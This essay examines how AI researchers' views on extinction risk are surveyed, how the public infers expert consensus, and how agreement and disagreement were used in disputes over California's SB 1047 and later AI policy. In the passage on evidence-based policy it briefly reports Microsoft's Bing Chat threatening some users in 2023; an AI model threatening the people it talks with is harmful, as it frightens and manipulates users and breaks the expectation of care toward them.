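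Counting authors at leading AI conferences avoids selecting people for their views on risk, but it leaves out people with other relevant knowledge. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI and ethics. Portfolio reports that the companies building the most advanced systems publish less and less at the conferences and journals AI Impacts uses, so their employees are probably underrepresented too. These employees have seen systems that other researchers haven't, though they also have more money at stake.

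Another approach is to judge people by their past predictions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to discount superforecasters' older estimates of how fast AI would improve. It is much weaker evidence about who is right on extinction, since someone can predict next year's models well and still be wrong about whether people will be able to control them. Superforecasters have also changed their minds. In spring 2026, their median date for AI reliably completing eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

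No single group has a strong enough claim to represent the others, so a survey should report each group separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. The organisers should also choose the groups before they see the answers. Otherwise, someone could pick whichever test of expertise gives the number they want, such as forecasting skill for a low number or knowledge of safety research for a high one.

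### Asking about facts and policies separately

In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents about extinction and also what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry that a slowdown would help less careful developers. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress.

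The share who preferred slower progress was smaller than the 47% who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If the people who answered the two questions were similar, at least a quarter of that worried group didn't want AI to slow down, even when falling behind competitors wasn't a concern. Counting people who didn't want a slowdown as seeing little danger would have misclassified all of these respondents.

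Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey that asked about the two subjects separately. Just over half of the respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 29% thought AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while four in ten thought it shouldn't.

These surveys still don't connect views on the danger to views on policy, because they don't ask whether a particular measure would work. A better survey would name a measure, such as mandatory testing, and ask the same people four things: how likely a stated harm is by a stated date without the measure, how likely it is with the measure, what the measure would cost, and whether they support it. Extinction and disempowerment would need separate questions. The answers would show whether opponents of the measure doubt the danger, doubt that the measure would reduce it, or object to the cost.

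The Initiative on Global Markets at the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of prominent economists, and in 2013 it asked them about raising the US federal minimum wage to $9 an hour. 34% agreed that the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 32% disagreed. The panel was also asked whether the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits to workers who kept or found jobs, to make the increase desirable, and 47% agreed while 11% disagreed. Someone who saw only the second result might have concluded that most economists expected no noticeable loss of jobs, though fewer than a third had said so.

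## How the public infers what experts agree on

People who infer expert opinion from the researchers they happen to read about also decide which of those researchers to take seriously. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people decide this, mostly for climate change.

### Accepting and rejecting the same expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) asked why the public disagrees about facts on which most scientists agree. Their explanation is *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit one's values. They surveyed about 1,500 US adults and placed them on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists respect authority and dislike interference with business. Egalitarian communitarians are suspicious of both inequality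 and unregulated commerce. Among egalitarian communitarians, 68% thought most experts agreed that human-caused global warming was happening, compared with 12% of hierarchical individualists.

The two groups may have followed different news, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked participants to imagine that a friend planned to read a book on a disputed risk and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The fictional author had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another and belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. Everyone saw these credentials, but some participants read a passage in which he called the risk serious, and others read one in which he called it slight or unproven.

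When the author presented climate change as a serious danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he played down the danger, hierarchical individualists were more likely to accept him than egalitarian communitarians were. Similar divisions appeared over burying nuclear waste and letting people carry concealed handguns.

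These participants were laypeople judging a highly qualified scientist on a technical question, so they had less reason to doubt him for an implausible conclusion than reviewers of a study can have. People who accept only the experts they already agree with can't use expert opinion to correct their own mistakes.

Readers who accept experts on one side more readily than those on the other will misjudge how many experts hold each view. Suppose that 90 of 100 scientists warn of a danger and 10 don't, and that a reader accepts as experts a quarter of those who warn and nine-tenths of the others. He will count about 22 experts who warn and nine who don't, so he will think roughly 71% of experts are worried, which is too low but still a clear majority. If his newspaper also quotes the two sides equally often, he will think only 22% are worried. A reader who badly underestimates agreement has therefore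 probably seen an unrepresentative selection of experts and also distrusted some of them.

Kahan and colleagues compared people's impressions of expert opinion with reports by the National Academy of Sciences. They found that neither egalitarian communitarians nor hierarchical individualists were consistently closer to the reports. The reports concluded that humans are warming the climate, but they also supported burying nuclear waste deep underground, which egalitarian communitarians were less likely to see as the expert view. The reports found the evidence on concealed handguns inconclusive.

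### Disliking the remedy

A reader's values can also lead him to doubt a problem because he dislikes the proposed solution, an effect that Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call *solution aversion*. In an experiment described in *Solution Aversion* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and others about one based on the free market and green technology.

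Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the proposed remedy was regulation, and 55% did when it was the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the remedy. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control played down the problem of violent burglary when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The remedy contains no information about the climate, so it gave the Republicans no direct reason to change their forecasts, but it may have given them an indirect one. A text that recommends new taxes sounds as if a left-wing campaigner wrote it, and a conservative might trust everything in it a little less, including what it says about temperature. If so, participants were reacting to an author they distrusted rather than an outcome they disliked. Campbell and Kay's results fit both explanations.

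They asked people about their own beliefs, not about what they thought scientists agreed on. But the results suggest that researchers who always present a danger with the same remedy will fail to convince some readers who would have believed in the danger if it had been presented alone. If those readers then dismiss the researchers as biased, in the way Kahan and colleagues observed, they will also lower their estimate of expert agreement.

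### Whether advocacy costs scientists credibility

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear people will stop trusting them on the facts. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a statement by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of findings to support for a specific policy. His credibility was about equally high in five of the six, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It was lower only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the versions changed how much participants trusted climate scientists in general.

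Floyd Zhang found much more damage in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (2023). In the summer of 2021, he told some of his roughly 4,000 American participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and asked for far fewer of its vaccine articles when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Among Biden supporters, trust rose slightly if at all, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

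In *Politicized Scientists*, Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg found a good deal of political comment in the Twitter posts of 98,000 scientists between 2016 and 2022. They then asked Americans to rate fictional academics whose posts were neutral, mildly political or strongly political. Participants found the neutral academics most credible. The more political the posts were, the less participants trusted the academic and the research, and trust fell most among those with opposing political views.

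These results are easier to reconcile if one considers what people learned from each message. Most Americans probably assume that climate scientists want to limit emissions, so they learn almost nothing about one who says so. Someone who had thought of *Nature* as neutral learns a good deal when it endorses a candidate. People can also infer some of a person's views on many other subjects from a party preference, whereas support for carbon limits is close to a climate scientist's own field.

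The nuclear result is harder to explain, because supporting nuclear power, as the climate scientist James Hansen does, departs from what people expect of environmentalists and might have increased the scientist's credibility. Participants may have thought the scientist was speaking outside his field, or they may have disliked nuclear power. Kotcher and colleagues tested only two specific policies, so their experiment can't show how many others would reduce a scientist's credibility.

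Average ratings can also hide a division. If an endorsement raised trust by five points in half of the public and lowered it by five in the other half, the average would not change. Zhang avoided this problem by reporting results separately for each of the two candidates' supporters.

Losing trust in a whole field weakens perceived consensus more than losing trust in one scientist. In the earlier example of ten experts who split 8 to 2, the likelihood ratio was 11.4. A reader who ignores one of the eight because of his politics is left with a ratio of 7.6. A reader who keeps all ten but now thinks each is 55% reliable instead of 60% is left with 3.3. If Zhang's result is typical, a political statement from a prominent scientific institution could do more harm than many statements by individual researchers. However, he measured trust soon after people read a single message, and some of the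 effect may wear off.

### How unrelated beliefs come to cluster

Kahan and colleagues studied people who already belonged to different cultural groups. The philosophers James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor asked whether opposing camps could form among people who had no such differences and cared only about the truth. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2021), they simulated a community of agents who start with random opinions on several unrelated questions.

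Each question is a choice between two options, such as an established medical treatment and a new one. The agents know how well the established treatment works, but they don't know that the new one is slightly better. In each round, agents who favour the new treatment try it and report the results to everyone. The agents then revise their opinions, but they give less weight to reports from agents who disagree with them, and they measure disagreement across all the questions together.

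Let P be the probability that a listener gives to a claim before he hears a report, and P′ the probability he would give it afterwards if he trusted the report completely. Let d be the distance between his opinions and the reporter's, and m a number that sets how quickly trust falls with distance. The rule then amounts to

new probability = P + (1 − d × m) × (P′ − P)

If the two agents agree about everything, d is 0 and the listener moves all the way to P′. Once d × m reaches 1, he ignores the report. (In a harsher version of the rule, which O'Connor and Weatherall used in earlier work, he moves in the opposite direction because he suspects a trick.)

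Suppose that X is the claim that a new drug works, and Y is the claim that a pesticide harms bees. Anna and Ben are both undecided about X, but Anna thinks Y is probably true and Ben thinks it is probably false. Carla, who thinks both are probably true, reports a result that would raise a fully trusting listener from 50% to 67% on X. To measure the distance between two people, square the difference between their opinions on each claim, add the squares and take the square root. With m at 1.5, this is what happens:

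| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on X before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Opinion on Y | 80% | 10% |
| Distance from Carla (70% on X, 90% on Y) | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Weight given to her report | 66% | none |
| Opinion on X after the report | 61% | 50% |

Anna and Ben now disagree about the drug because they disagreed about bees. Anna's opinions are also closer to Carla's than before, so she will give Carla's next report more weight, while Ben goes on ignoring Carla. After many rounds, the community can split into two factions, one that accepts both claims and one that doubts both, though no evidence connects the claims. With different starting opinions, one faction could just as easily have accepted the claim about the drug and doubted the one about the pesticide.

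In such a community, a stranger could predict people's views on the drug from their views on the pesticide. The same would happen if Y were a policy, such as a pause in AI development, and the agents measured distance by policy views as well as factual beliefs. Labels such as "doomer" would then become more accurate over time, and each side would seem to have good reason to distrust the other. Opinions within a faction would also be far from independent, because its members would have relied on the same reports.

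Trusting people less because they disagree with you about another question, Y, can be reasonable, since someone who is wrong about Y may be a poor judge of evidence in general. But the agents can't independently check who is wrong about Y, so they judge by their own opinions.

The simulations show that this process can divide a community, but not how often it does, because that depends on m, which nobody has measured for scientists. When m is low, agents listen to almost everyone and usually agree on the right answers. Real camps can also have other causes, such as shared employers.

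### Telling people what scientists agree on

If people misjudge how much experts agree, one remedy is to tell them. A *consensus message* states what share of experts agree on something; the best-known example is the 97% figure for human-caused warming. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that such messages work through a "gateway belief". In their model, the message first raises a person's estimate of scientific agreement, which makes them more certain that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying. Those beliefs then increase their support for action. The researchers tested the model on about 1,100 Americans and reported that the data fitted it.

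Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He accepted that the message had raised people's estimates of scientific agreement. But he found that people who read it did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs about the climate or in their support for action.

Kahan and the original team could read the same data so differently because the gateway model combines experimental and correlational evidence. The researchers randomly chose who saw the message, so they could be confident that it caused the rise in estimated agreement. They could not randomly assign people's estimates of agreement, so they had to rely on a correlation for the second step, from those estimates to support for action. Suppose the message raises estimates by 13 points, and people whose estimates are 10 points higher tend to score 2 points higher on support for action.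 Under the model, the message would account for a 2.6-point gain in support. But if some people support action first and then assume that scientists agree with them, the true gain would be smaller and could be zero.

van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, replied that Kahan's own theory had made a worse prediction. If people accept only the evidence that suits their values, consensus messages should push opposing groups further apart, and by and large experiments had not found this.

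The original study was also too small to detect the effects in dispute. If scores for support have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, researchers need about 10,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a one-point difference. Finding no significant difference among 1,100 people therefore does not rule out a small effect. In 2019 van der Linden and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans and found a direct effect on support for action. Conservatives changed their beliefs more than others did.

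*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message telling people that scientists agree raised perceived agreement by 0.55 standard deviations on average, and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12.

Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues found much the same outside the United States in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), an experiment with 10,527 people. The message that scientists agree on human-caused warming raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the question. It did not directly increase support for public action. A random person who saw the message would give a higher estimate of agreement than a random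 person who didn't about 63% of the time, and would hold the stronger belief about 52% or 53% of the time.

These differences in belief are small partly because a correct estimate of agreement shouldn't change most people's beliefs much. Suppose an undecided reader treats climate scientists like the ten independent experts in the earlier example. If he thinks 80% of them agree, he should be 92% sure of the claim. If he then learns that 97% agree, he should be 98% sure, so a 17-point rise in his estimate of agreement should raise his belief by only 6 points. If he would support a carbon tax at any probability above 50%, his policy position shouldn't change.

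Većkalov and colleagues also tested a longer message, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. It worked only as well as the shorter one. Calling something a crisis is partly a value judgement, so adding the word gives critics a reason to call the message political.

The messages had larger effects on people who had underestimated scientific agreement, including people on the right and people who trusted climate scientists less. This suggests that such audiences don't reject everything scientists tell them. However, Većkalov and colleagues used online convenience samples and measured people's views straight after the message. Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov (2016) also found that consensus information changed Americans' beliefs but not their policy views. They questioned their participants again six months later, but the results were inconclusive.

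### What a consensus tells people about scientists

In *Learning From and About Scientists* (2024), Reed Orchinik and colleagues point out that people who hear that nearly all scientists agree also learn something about the scientists. They might infer that climate scientists are skilled enough to have found the right answer, or that climate scientists follow one another. The researchers tested this in an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans and estimated that changes in the scientists' perceived credibility, especially their perceived skill, could account for up to about 40% of the effect of consensus information on belief in human-caused climate change.

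Someone who already doubts a claim can reasonably draw the opposite conclusion about the scientists. Suppose readers think that a field is either honest, in which case its members would nearly all accept the claim only if it were true, or captured, in which case they would all accept it whatever the evidence. Three readers hear that nearly all the scientists accept the claim. Bayes's theorem gives these results:

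| Reader | Claim is true: before | Claim is true: after | Field is captured: before | Field is captured: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 80% | 98% | 10% | 12% |
| Doubter | 30% | 68% | 20% | 45% |
| Hostile | 5% | 10% | 50% | 95% |

All three readers become more confident in the claim, but the hostile reader mainly becomes more confident that the scientists are biased. He thought the claim was almost certainly false, so bias across the field seems to him a far better explanation for the agreement than the claim being true. To persuade him, someone would have to show that the scientists could have reached a different answer, for example by pointing to dissenters whose work journals still publish.

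Few readers can be this hostile, since the message in the 27-country study worked better, on average, with people who distrusted climate scientists. Orchinik and colleagues also found that perceptions of scientists can change. They tested two more messages meant to improve those perceptions, and both increased belief in climate change beyond what the consensus information had achieved.

Advocacy can change how likely people think it is that a field is captured. Suppose the doubter in the table had initially put the chance of capture at 50% instead of 20%, perhaps because he had read that the field's leading journal endorsed a candidate. The same consensus would then have raised his belief in the claim only from 30% to 46%.

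### Messages about a policy

In *Communicating Doctors' Consensus Persistently Increases COVID-19 Vaccinations*, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 doctors in the Czech Republic and found that 90% trusted the vaccines. In a representative sample of 2,101 Czech adults, nine out of ten underestimated this figure, and the most common guess was 50%. The researchers told some of the adults the true figure and followed everyone for nine months. Those who were told were more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference lasted.

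Whether a vaccine deserves trust is mostly a technical question, and the only decision that depended on it was whether to get the injection. Scientists' support for expanding nuclear power is a policy position, so it also reflects their values and their views on cost. In one experiment, researchers recruited about 1,600 Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant guessed what share of a group (scientists, their own party or the opposing party) supported expanding nuclear energy, saw a figure for that group, and guessed again.

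The figure for scientists was 65%, from a 2015 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Participants who saw it raised their guesses by about nine points more than those who saw a figure for one of the parties. The researchers took this as support for consensus messages, but they had no comparison group that saw no figure. More conservative participants raised their guesses about scientists less. Distrust of scientists could explain this, as the researchers suggest, but American conservatives also support nuclear power more and may have guessed high to begin with.

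Participants who learned about their own party tended to end up with lower guesses. The researchers compared this to a backfire effect, in which people move away from a message's claim. But the participants may simply have been correcting guesses that were too high. Only 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy in a 2022 Gallup poll, so a Democrat who had guessed 50% should have lowered his guess after seeing the true figure. In one analysis of attitudes, people whose guesses rose more had a better opinion of nuclear power, but in another they had a worse one. It is safest to conclude only that people changed their guesses.

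Even if the message had persuaded people, it isn't clear that it should have. The association's members come from every field of science, and a biologist has no special knowledge of reactor costs. A reader who fears accidents more than most scientists do could accept all their technical judgements and still have good reason to oppose new plants. To decide, he would need to know separately how many specialists think modern reactors are safe, how many think they are affordable, and how sure they are.

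*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages about AI led people to think that more scientists agreed. People who perceived more agreement also tended to have more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. Beliefs mattered more for people who gave low ratings to scientists' ability to work together ("collective scientific efficacy"), and hope mattered more for people who gave high ratings.

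The effects on support were indirect, so Kahan's objection to the gateway model applies here as well. People who already liked AI may have been more likely to think that scientists liked it too. The phrase "socially good AI" also contains a favourable judgement. Scientists could agree that AI for diagnosing disease deserves support and still disagree about whether companies should build more powerful general systems.

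Someone with the opposite aim could use AI Impacts' surveys to write an equally truthful message, because about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. A researcher could agree with both messages, but they would probably push the public in opposite directions on regulation. Whoever chooses which point of agreement to publicise can therefore influence policy without misreporting anyone's opinion.

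### Whether AI researchers mean what they say

According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), Politico commissioned a poll about AI in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each country between 13 and 15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Between 55% and 65% of respondents thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for pausing development ranged from 45% to 51%, and support for continuing it from 31% to 40%.

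*Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that the poll also asked whether employees of AI laboratories really believed that "AI will kill us all" or were using such warnings to market their products. In all six countries, respondents leaned towards thinking the warnings were sincere. Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to call them marketing.

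If companies would issue the same warnings whatever their staff believed, the warnings would tell readers nothing about what the staff believe (a likelihood ratio of 1). How much readers can learn from a warning therefore depends on whether they think this is the case. The partisan difference resembles what Kahan and colleagues found, but Trump had also called the warnings a "hoax", so some of his voters may have been following him rather than judging the researchers for themselves.

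The choice between sincerity and marketing leaves out several reasonable opinions. A respondent might think, as Yann LeCun does, that the fears are overblown, and still believe that the people who express them are honest. Another might think that lab staff sincerely see a 10% chance of extinction, which is a much weaker belief than that AI "will" kill everyone. Both would probably have chosen "sincere", as would people who found the warnings completely convincing.

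Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Dima quotes, thinks the poll shows a typical panic about a new technology. He notes that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. He says "fear is outrunning experience" for now, but expects experience to catch up. Using a chatbot may well change what people think of AI's benefits, but it would tell them little about whether anyone could control a far more powerful system. On that question, regular users depend on researchers' testimony almost as much as everyone else.

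The poll question was about lab employees who had given warnings, so it didn't measure how many researchers people thought shared those employees' fears. Someone could think the warnings were sincere but came from a small minority, or suspect a few companies of exaggerating and still believe most researchers were worried. To measure perceived consensus, a pollster would have to ask people what percentage of AI researchers they think would give extinction at least a 10% chance, and compare their guesses with the researchers' own answers.

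## How agreement and disagreement are used in disputes over AI policy

Politicians and campaigners usually cite expert opinion about AI to support a policy. They often argue either that governments should restrict AI because experts agree it is dangerous, or that governments should wait because experts disagree. Both arguments omit most of the reasoning needed to get from what researchers believe to what anyone should do.

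### What the two arguments assume

The case for restriction needs at least five premises:

1. Most AI researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This is a fact about researchers, which a good survey could establish.
2. They are probably right. This is a technical question, and their agreement is evidence on it only to the extent that they are reliable and judge independently.
3. The danger is great enough to justify government action. This depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is and partly on values, such as how much future generations matter.
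4. The proposed restriction would reduce the danger. This is a factual question too, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether companies would obey a law or other countries would copy it.
5. The restriction is worth its cost. This depends on economic forecasts and on values.

The case for waiting needs just as many:

1. AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A survey could establish this as well.
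2. Nobody therefore knows how likely a catastrophe is. Disagreement is often a sign of weak evidence, but some of the researchers may simply be better informed than others.
3. Governments should not impose costly rules until someone has shown that the danger is real. This is a choice about the burden of proof. Drug regulators make the opposite choice when they require a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.
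4. Better evidence will arrive, and it will arrive before any serious harm. This is a forecast about research and about the speed of AI progress.
5. Acting too early would be worse than acting too late. This depends on costs and values.

A count of experts helps assess only the first two premises of each argument. A divided field can justify more action than a united one. Suppose a measure costs 2 and would remove a tenth of the risk of a loss of 1,000. If ten researchers all think AI could cause that loss but put the chance at 0.5%, the measure has an expected benefit of 0.5, which is less than its cost. If five of them say 20% and five say zero, an observer who trusts them equally should put the chance at 10%, so the expected benefit is 10 and the measure is worth its cost.

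Waiting can still be the better choice, because a government that waits may discover that it never needed the measure. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and h the probability that, if it is real, the harm comes before the evidence. As in the earlier decision rule, L is the loss, r the share of the risk that the measure removes and C its cost. If waiting would eventually settle whether the danger is real, acting now is better only when

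p × h × r × L > C × (1 − p × (1 − h))

The left-hand side is the expected loss from acting too late. The right-hand side is the expected saving from waiting, since a government that waits pays for the measure only if the danger is real and the evidence comes in time. If p is 10%, L is 1,000 and r is 10%, a government should go ahead with a measure that costs 2 only if h is above about 18%, and with one that costs 0.1 only if h is above about 1%. Two people who agree about p can therefore disagree about waiting because one expects AI to improve much faster, or because they have different measures in mind.

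### What researchers wrote about SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Fortune (2024) reported that developers would have had to test these models for safety and limit any risks they found. Developers who failed to take reasonable care could also have been liable if their models helped cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon.

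Researchers on both sides of the debate over California's AI bill SB 1047 wrote to the state's leaders. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), written by three computer scientists and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, supported the bill. A larger group of university researchers signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, and employees of AI companies signed a statement described in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

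The best-known opponent, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, objected in a Fortune article to the bill's liability rules and to its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down (Li, 2024). The 228 signatories of *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* included Yann LeCun and many company founders and investors. California's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, quoted a statement of opposition signed by faculty and students at the University of California and two other universities (CalChamber, 2024).

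| Authors or signatories | Position | On the danger | On the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | For | Risks are "probable and significant enough" to require precautions | The bare minimum, and a light burden |
| Academics | For | The risk of mass harm from future systems is real | Flexible, and gives developers a reason to be careful |
| Company employees, in Axios | For | The most powerful models may soon pose severe risks | Testing and safeguards are feasible |
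| Li | Against | No estimate of catastrophic risk | Harms open-source developers and universities, and ignores bias and deepfakes |
| Signatories of the veto letter | Against | No estimate | Stifles open-source AI and lacks a basis in evidence |
| University researchers, in CalChamber | Against | Unclear | Damages the economy for "hypothetical public benefits" |

The supporters made one claim about the danger and another about the bill. A reader could accept that AI might soon help someone make a biological weapon and still doubt that liability rules would prevent it.

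The opponents wrote mostly about the bill. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 20% could agree with each of Li's objections. She also wrote that she was not against governing AI. The phrase "hypothetical public benefits" could mean that the danger is imaginary or that the bill would do nothing about a real one.

Signatories of the veto letter gave very different reasons in the comments they added. Rohan Tandon, a manager at a technology company, thought real artificial intelligence was unlikely within 100 years. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute feared that companies would copy one another's safety practices to avoid liability and so stop improving them. Tandon doubted the danger, whereas Chilson's objection makes sense only if safety practices matter. John Bradley, who worked at an investment firm, saw "enough disagreement" to respect the opposition of brilliant AI thinkers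 and pause the effort to regulate.

The supporters also had different concerns. The academics wrote that they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address". One of them was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that current methods will lead to human-level AI. Inferring his technical views from his support for SB 1047 would have given the wrong answer.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, appealed to expert standing when his office announced that the two most cited AI researchers of all time, Hinton and Bengio, supported it. Their citations are a good reason to listen to them about AI models, but a much weaker one to trust their predictions of how a liability law would affect start-ups.

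Part of the dispute was about what the bill said, rather than about AI or values. Brookings found that opponents had misrepresented the bill on four important points, including how confident a developer had to be that a model was safe and which copies the shutdown requirement covered. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that her account of developers' liability did not match his understanding of the bill. An outsider who saw two eminent researchers on opposite sides could easily have assumed they disagreed about the technology.

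Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He nevertheless agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, but insisted that any California law be based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked Li to lead a group of researchers who would advise on future rules.

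### How much evidence to demand

Many others made the same demand for evidence. Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, including Li, published the most careful case for waiting, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They observed that researchers did not agree on the evidence relevant to AI policy, and gave the debate over SB 1047 as an example. They concluded that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

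For the meantime, they recommended more research on the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, more transparency from developers, and early-warning tests for dangerous abilities. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible future conditions to policy responses. For example, governments might decide now what to do if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A researcher who puts the chance of that at 1% could still agree on the response with one who puts it at 50%.

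The weakness of the argument is that Bommasani and colleagues set a high standard for acting but none for failing to act. They also didn't define "high". Health officials often want randomised trials, which are impossible for human extinction, while economic policymakers accept models and forecasts. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, noted that many people who called for "evidence-based" policy were sceptical of catastrophic risks and critical of SB 1047. It took their calls to imply that governments should ignore those risks until researchers learned more.

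In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and those without precedent leave no record until they happen. Engineers had taken reassurance from the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

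"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper argues that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting.

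The rule for waiting given above supports them on this point. Process rules usually have a low C. They also lower h, because a government that requires companies to report incidents is more likely to learn of a danger in time. This assumes that the reports are informative and officials can understand them. If companies filed thousands of pages that nobody read, governments would spend money on the rules without learning of dangers any sooner.

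Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. They invite readers to guess which of three quotations is about AI rather than tobacco or climate change. The AI quotation comes from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter urging Wiener to set SB 1047 aside, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The wording resembles the industry's, but tobacco companies asked for more research when they already had strong evidence of harm. In 2024 there had been no mass-casualty event involving AI to study.

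They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had undeclared ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Li had co-founded the start-up World Labs, and Joelle Pineau was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. In October 2024 the group added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Readers should have known about these ties before deciding how far to trust the article, but the ties don't show that its recommended standard of evidence is wrong. Casper and Hadfield-Menell had also taken a side on the bill by signing the academics' letter supporting it. Ion Stoica, one of the five, was the first signatory of the letter against it.

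The two groups disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Both want to know more about what developers are doing. They differ mainly on whether the law should require disclosure now, and on who bears the burden of proof until the evidence improves. In June 2025 the group Newsom had appointed published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), with Li as one of its three leaders and Rishi Bommasani as a lead writer. That September Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which includes a process rule requiring critical safety incidents to be reported.

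### Forecasts and recommendations in September 2026

The argument returned in September 2026, this time started by people inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams, he claimed that many colleagues privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* that Coxon himself estimated a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade.

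Coxon made three kinds of claim. The first was about what his colleagues believed, which an anonymous survey could check. The second was his own forecast, which covered about ten years, whereas the fear he attributed to his colleagues covered about four and came with no probability, since "could" is compatible with almost any. The third was a judgment that the companies were acting irresponsibly, which depends on how much risk anyone may impose on other people and on what would happen if the companies stopped. Someone who put the risk at 1% might therefore agree with him, while someone who put it at 10% might disagree because they think a less careful rival would take over.

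Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, supported Coxon's warning but added that "the risk from present models is low". These statements are consistent because the danger he fears comes from future models. Supporters of waiting could quote the low present risk, while supporters of restriction could quote the 10% figure. Neither statement is a policy recommendation, and someone with Hubinger's forecast could favour a pause, stricter testing or just more alignment research.

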